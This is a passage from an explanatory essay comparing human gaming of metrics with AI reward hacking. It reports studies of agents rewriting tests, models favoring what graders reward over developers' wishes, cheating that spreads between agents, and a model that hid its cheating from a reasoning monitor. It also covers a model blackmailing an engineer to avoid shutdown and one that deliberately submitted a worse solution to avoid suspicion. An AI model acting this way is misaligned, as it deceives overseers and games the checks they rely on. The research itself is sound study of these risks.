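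Arena also argues that leaderboards are useful for finding the best version of a model. When versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect a real preference among voters.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favored companies knew they could test many versions. Arena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the system can handle. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models on it.

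After the criticism, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes. New votes would remove the advantage of a lucky first score, but not the advantage of tailoring a model to the tastes of Arena's voters, because new voters would probably share those tastes.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

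A score can also overstate a model's usefulness without any contamination or selective reporting, because the test checks only part of what users need. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a review of 296 AI-written fixes to bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI had examined. The reviewers were four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

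The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Some were badly written, some broke something else, and some did not properly fix the bug. The figure of about half is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. With the same adjustment, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than on the benchmark.

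METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after hearing the maintainer's objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for today's models.

### Gains that leaked answers can't explain

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

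Contamination could in principle inflate that score too, but it can't explain how AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answers to hard problems in a reasonable time. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The next month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. These proofs come with versions that a computer can check line by line, so an argument that only looked convincing would have failed the check.

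The proofs show what the best systems can achieve, but not how reliable they are. Companies announce the famous problems their systems solve and have less reason to list the ones their systems fail to solve. A system that is good at mathematics also won't necessarily be good at work where nobody can check the answers as precisely.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using real freelance projects that clients paid for. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

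Developers may have trained their models on similar projects, but an agent that learns to produce professional work this way has learned something clients will pay for. The kind of inflation found elsewhere also can't explain an increase this large. Even if the new score were 16 points too high, about the size of the larger drop on MaxxBench, the true score would be ten times the 2025 result. However, the best agent still did worse than the professional on most projects.

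### Programmers who use AI

Companies that use AI also have numbers to report. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted per month. An engineer could have met the target by splitting every change in two, without doing any more work.

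*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The researchers found little sign of gaming. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work to raise the count would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

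This is good evidence against the crudest kinds of gaming, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software. AI makes extra lines of code very easy to produce, so a longer change may not contain more work. Human review also declined, so some faults may have gone unnoticed. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues say that their checks do not establish the value of the added code. They link about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time and could have had other causes.

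*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
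|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

A company that judged its programmers by commits would report a 180% increase, while its users would get only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide when a product is ready. The gap is not evidence of gaming, because these developers had no common target to meet, but it shows how much room for gaming there would be if an employer began to reward commits or lines of code.

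Releases are an imperfect measure too, because some may contain far more than others, so the researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones.

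## What does the evidence about people say about AI systems trained on a proxy?

A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests can fix the program or rewrite the tests. Rewriting the tests is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. In reward hacking, the AI system inflates the score, whereas developers inflate it themselves when they train a model on leaked benchmark questions.

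Teachers and surgeons know that others will judge them by a number, and they decide how to respond. A model can hack its reward without this knowledge, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. But experiments from 2026 suggest that some models take account of what their grader rewards.

### How training raises a reward

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust its behavior by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the model slightly so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

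Automatic tests can grade an AI model's answer to a programming problem, but no such test exists for a request to explain inflation to a child. Developers therefore ask people to choose between pairs of answers, and train a second AI model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model's score stands in for what people would prefer.

Both kinds of grader are proxies. If people usually prefer longer answers because they contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Training will then make answers longer even when a short one would be better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports this problem in its experiments.

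### When a higher reward means worse answers

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far developers can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used those to pick answers, and scored the picked answers with the large model.

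The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that

true quality = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *divergence*, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from what the original model would normally produce. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as n rises. The number α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the gains turn into losses. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives:

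| d | True quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 5, and by d = 10 the answers are no better than the original model's, although the small reward model's score has kept rising. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β). Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers, far more than the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tried. A poor reward model has a larger β. If β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers.

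Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the losses. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They attributed the losses mostly to extremal failure, where a measure pushed too far stops tracking the goal. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the formula might not hold for models that could.

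Later work extended the formula to newer training methods that adjust the model directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that too much optimization with these methods can also make the model worse, and that the reinforcement learning version of the formula, d(α − β log d), fits the results well.

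Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of data. If people have made M comparisons between answers and the divergence is K, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once K passes log M, more optimization can't produce any improvement that the data support, and it may do harm. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so a thousand times as much data doubles the useful divergence but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in results.

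Both studies use a large reward model's score as the true measure of quality, so they leave out any difference between what people choose and what is good for them. Still, they show the whole curve from improvement to harm. Researchers can't do that for schools, because no state would raise the stakes of its tests in dozens of small steps to find the point at which children begin to learn less.

### Models that side with their grader

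A model can usually earn a high reward either by doing what its designers want or by inferring what the grader checks for and producing that. The two kinds of model behave the same until the grader rewards something other than what the designers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out which kind of model results from training.

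The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

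| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what the documents said the grader rewarded, even when the company's leaders wanted the opposite. The documents' effect was 62 points larger than earlier in training.

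Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as the type of quotation mark. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model were more likely to follow the grader's preference over that of users or developers. The versions differed much less when the documents gave conflicting preferences from two other authorities. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to any document.

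The effect was also stronger in a model trained to cheat. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a copy that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Training that rewards cheating does not necessarily cause egregious misbehavior of other kinds, though. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports none after training the same open model, and another called Kimi K2.5, on many coding tasks that they could pass by cheating.

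The o3 result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models favor the grader.

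### Why varied training might make this worse

Developers could try to prevent narrow tricks by training a model on many kinds of task, but working out what the grader checks is useful on all of them. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 problems. If they are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward 1,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, the same trick can earn a reward only ten times, while a habit of looking for what the grader checks can still earn one 1,000 times.

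*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still end up dominant if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and safety organizations, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments like the one in *Physics of RL* on real models.

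Honest problem-solving also works across many tasks, so the argument doesn't show that variety favors reward-seeking over honesty. Whether it does depends on how often the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards bad work on 50 of the 1,000 problems, reward-seeking earns more than honesty on those 50 and at least as much on the rest.

Judging schools by several tests has the same weakness if one drill raises scores on all of them.

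### Training on the test

Anthropic has run an experiment that closely resembles coaching. When tested on fictional dilemmas, its models had sometimes done harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose original training data predated the test's publication.

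| Extra training | Harmful choices on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and the reasons for it | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits that used other situations. In schools, a gain on one test that doesn't carry over to another is the usual sign of score inflation. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test after training on similar dilemmas. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of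 training risky because it hides a problem without doing much to solve it.

The conversations in the last row contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of dilemmas, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit. The conversations were quite unlike the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

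So training can produce improvements that carry over to new situations, as good teaching does. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, likewise found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behavior in areas the training had not covered. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if its other training encouraged hacking.

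Audits of AI systems have another weakness: a model may recognize that it is being audited. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about being tested as reinforcement learning progressed, and it reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some safety tests. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. This is why they used training documents instead of just stating the grader's preference in the question.

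A similar problem arises in nursing homes, which schedule more staff around the time of an inspection. But an inspector can see an ordinary day by arriving unannounced. A test for an AI system must also resemble ordinary use, because the model can rely only on the text it is given to tell whether it is being tested.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly use teams of agents that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

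Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Marking the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. It also shows the agent a method that works. A rejected cheat still shows the method, which may be why so many agents copied it.

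Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a cheat accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other researchers found the opposite ranking with different models from the same companies, so the difference may depend on the task.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors but not whether that code had been accepted. Vaid instructed one agent to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated reached only 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so planting a cheating agent does not always lead others to cheat.

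### How far the comparison with people holds

Several researchers have argued that gaming by people and by machines has a common cause. In *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (2023), Yohan John and colleagues propose that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, it creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They apply this to schools, economies, brains and evolution as well as machine learning, and note that the failure is often only partial. The idea explains why the same pattern recurs, but it can't predict how large the effect will be in a given case. In schools alone, the share of a gain in test scores that was real has ranged from nearly all to almost none.

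In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward to an employment contract. No contract can list everything an employer wants, but law and custom fill many of the gaps. A person whose job is to move boxes knows not to knock over a vase, even if nobody said so. A machine has no such background unless its designers supply it. This difference doesn't explain Vaid's results, however, because the agents there broke a rule stated in their instructions.

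The evidence on coaching applies well to AI systems, as the Anthropic experiment shows, and so does the evidence on altering records. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four training environments with loopholes, including one that let them tamper with their own reward, and found that they often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A teacher who corrects only some of a pupil's answers may also be trying to avoid suspicion.

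An agent can also raise its pass rate through selection, by deleting a failing test, just as a school can by exempting a weak pupil. These experiments did not measure selection.

People's motives are harder to match in AI systems. Teachers in New York seem to have raised scores partly out of sympathy for pupils who had narrowly failed, but a model in training has no pupil to help. An AI system that grades work by people or other agents could in principle be lenient, but Vaid's AI reviewer was very strict.

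Punishment also affects a model differently from a teacher. A teacher weighs what she would gain by cheating against the chance of losing her job. A model has no job to lose, and a penalty in training works by making the punished behavior less common. If the grader catches only some cheating, training can favor the kind it misses. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalized a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions.

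In the multitask model of teaching, coaching does harm because it takes limited hours away from other teaching. An AI system can attempt far more problems than a teacher has time for, but reward hacking can still keep it from learning. Once a trick earns full marks on a problem, training doesn't favor a real solution over the trick, and the model stops getting better at solving that problem. Atlanta's pupils lost out in a similar way when false scores hid their need for help.

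Teachers also vary more than copies of an AI agent do. In New York, the share of just-failing scores that teachers raised varied widely from school to school. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which applies a model from evolutionary economics to AI agents, points out that all copies of an agent follow the same policy. Using more copies therefore doesn't spread the risk of a bad policy the way hiring different teachers might.

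The Regents evidence gives reason to doubt that higher stakes explain gaming. Teachers altered scores before the accountability systems existed, and bonuses did not make them do it more. Vaid's agents also cheated when they had nothing to gain, since their training was finished and no reward could change them. Their cheating depended on what others seemed to accept. Of 68 lone agents whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left this out and whose shared record was empty.

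Dee and colleagues likewise saw altering Regents scores as a cultural norm, which a department would largely lose if all its teachers left. Vaid found a similar pattern in AI agents. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to 32%. The causes may be quite different, though. A teacher remembers her colleagues for years, whereas an agent is continuing a text that already contains a successful cheat, and earlier reinforcement learning may have made it more inclined to copy one.

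Researchers can investigate such causes more directly in machines. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of o3 different beliefs about what was rewarded, an experiment that is impossible with teachers. But some remedies work even when the cause is unknown. Central grading stopped New York teachers from raising Regents scores, although their motives remained uncertain, and keeping an agent from changing its own tests should work for the same reason. That restriction would not have helped in Vaid's experiments, where the agents left the faulty test alone and wrote code to satisfy it.
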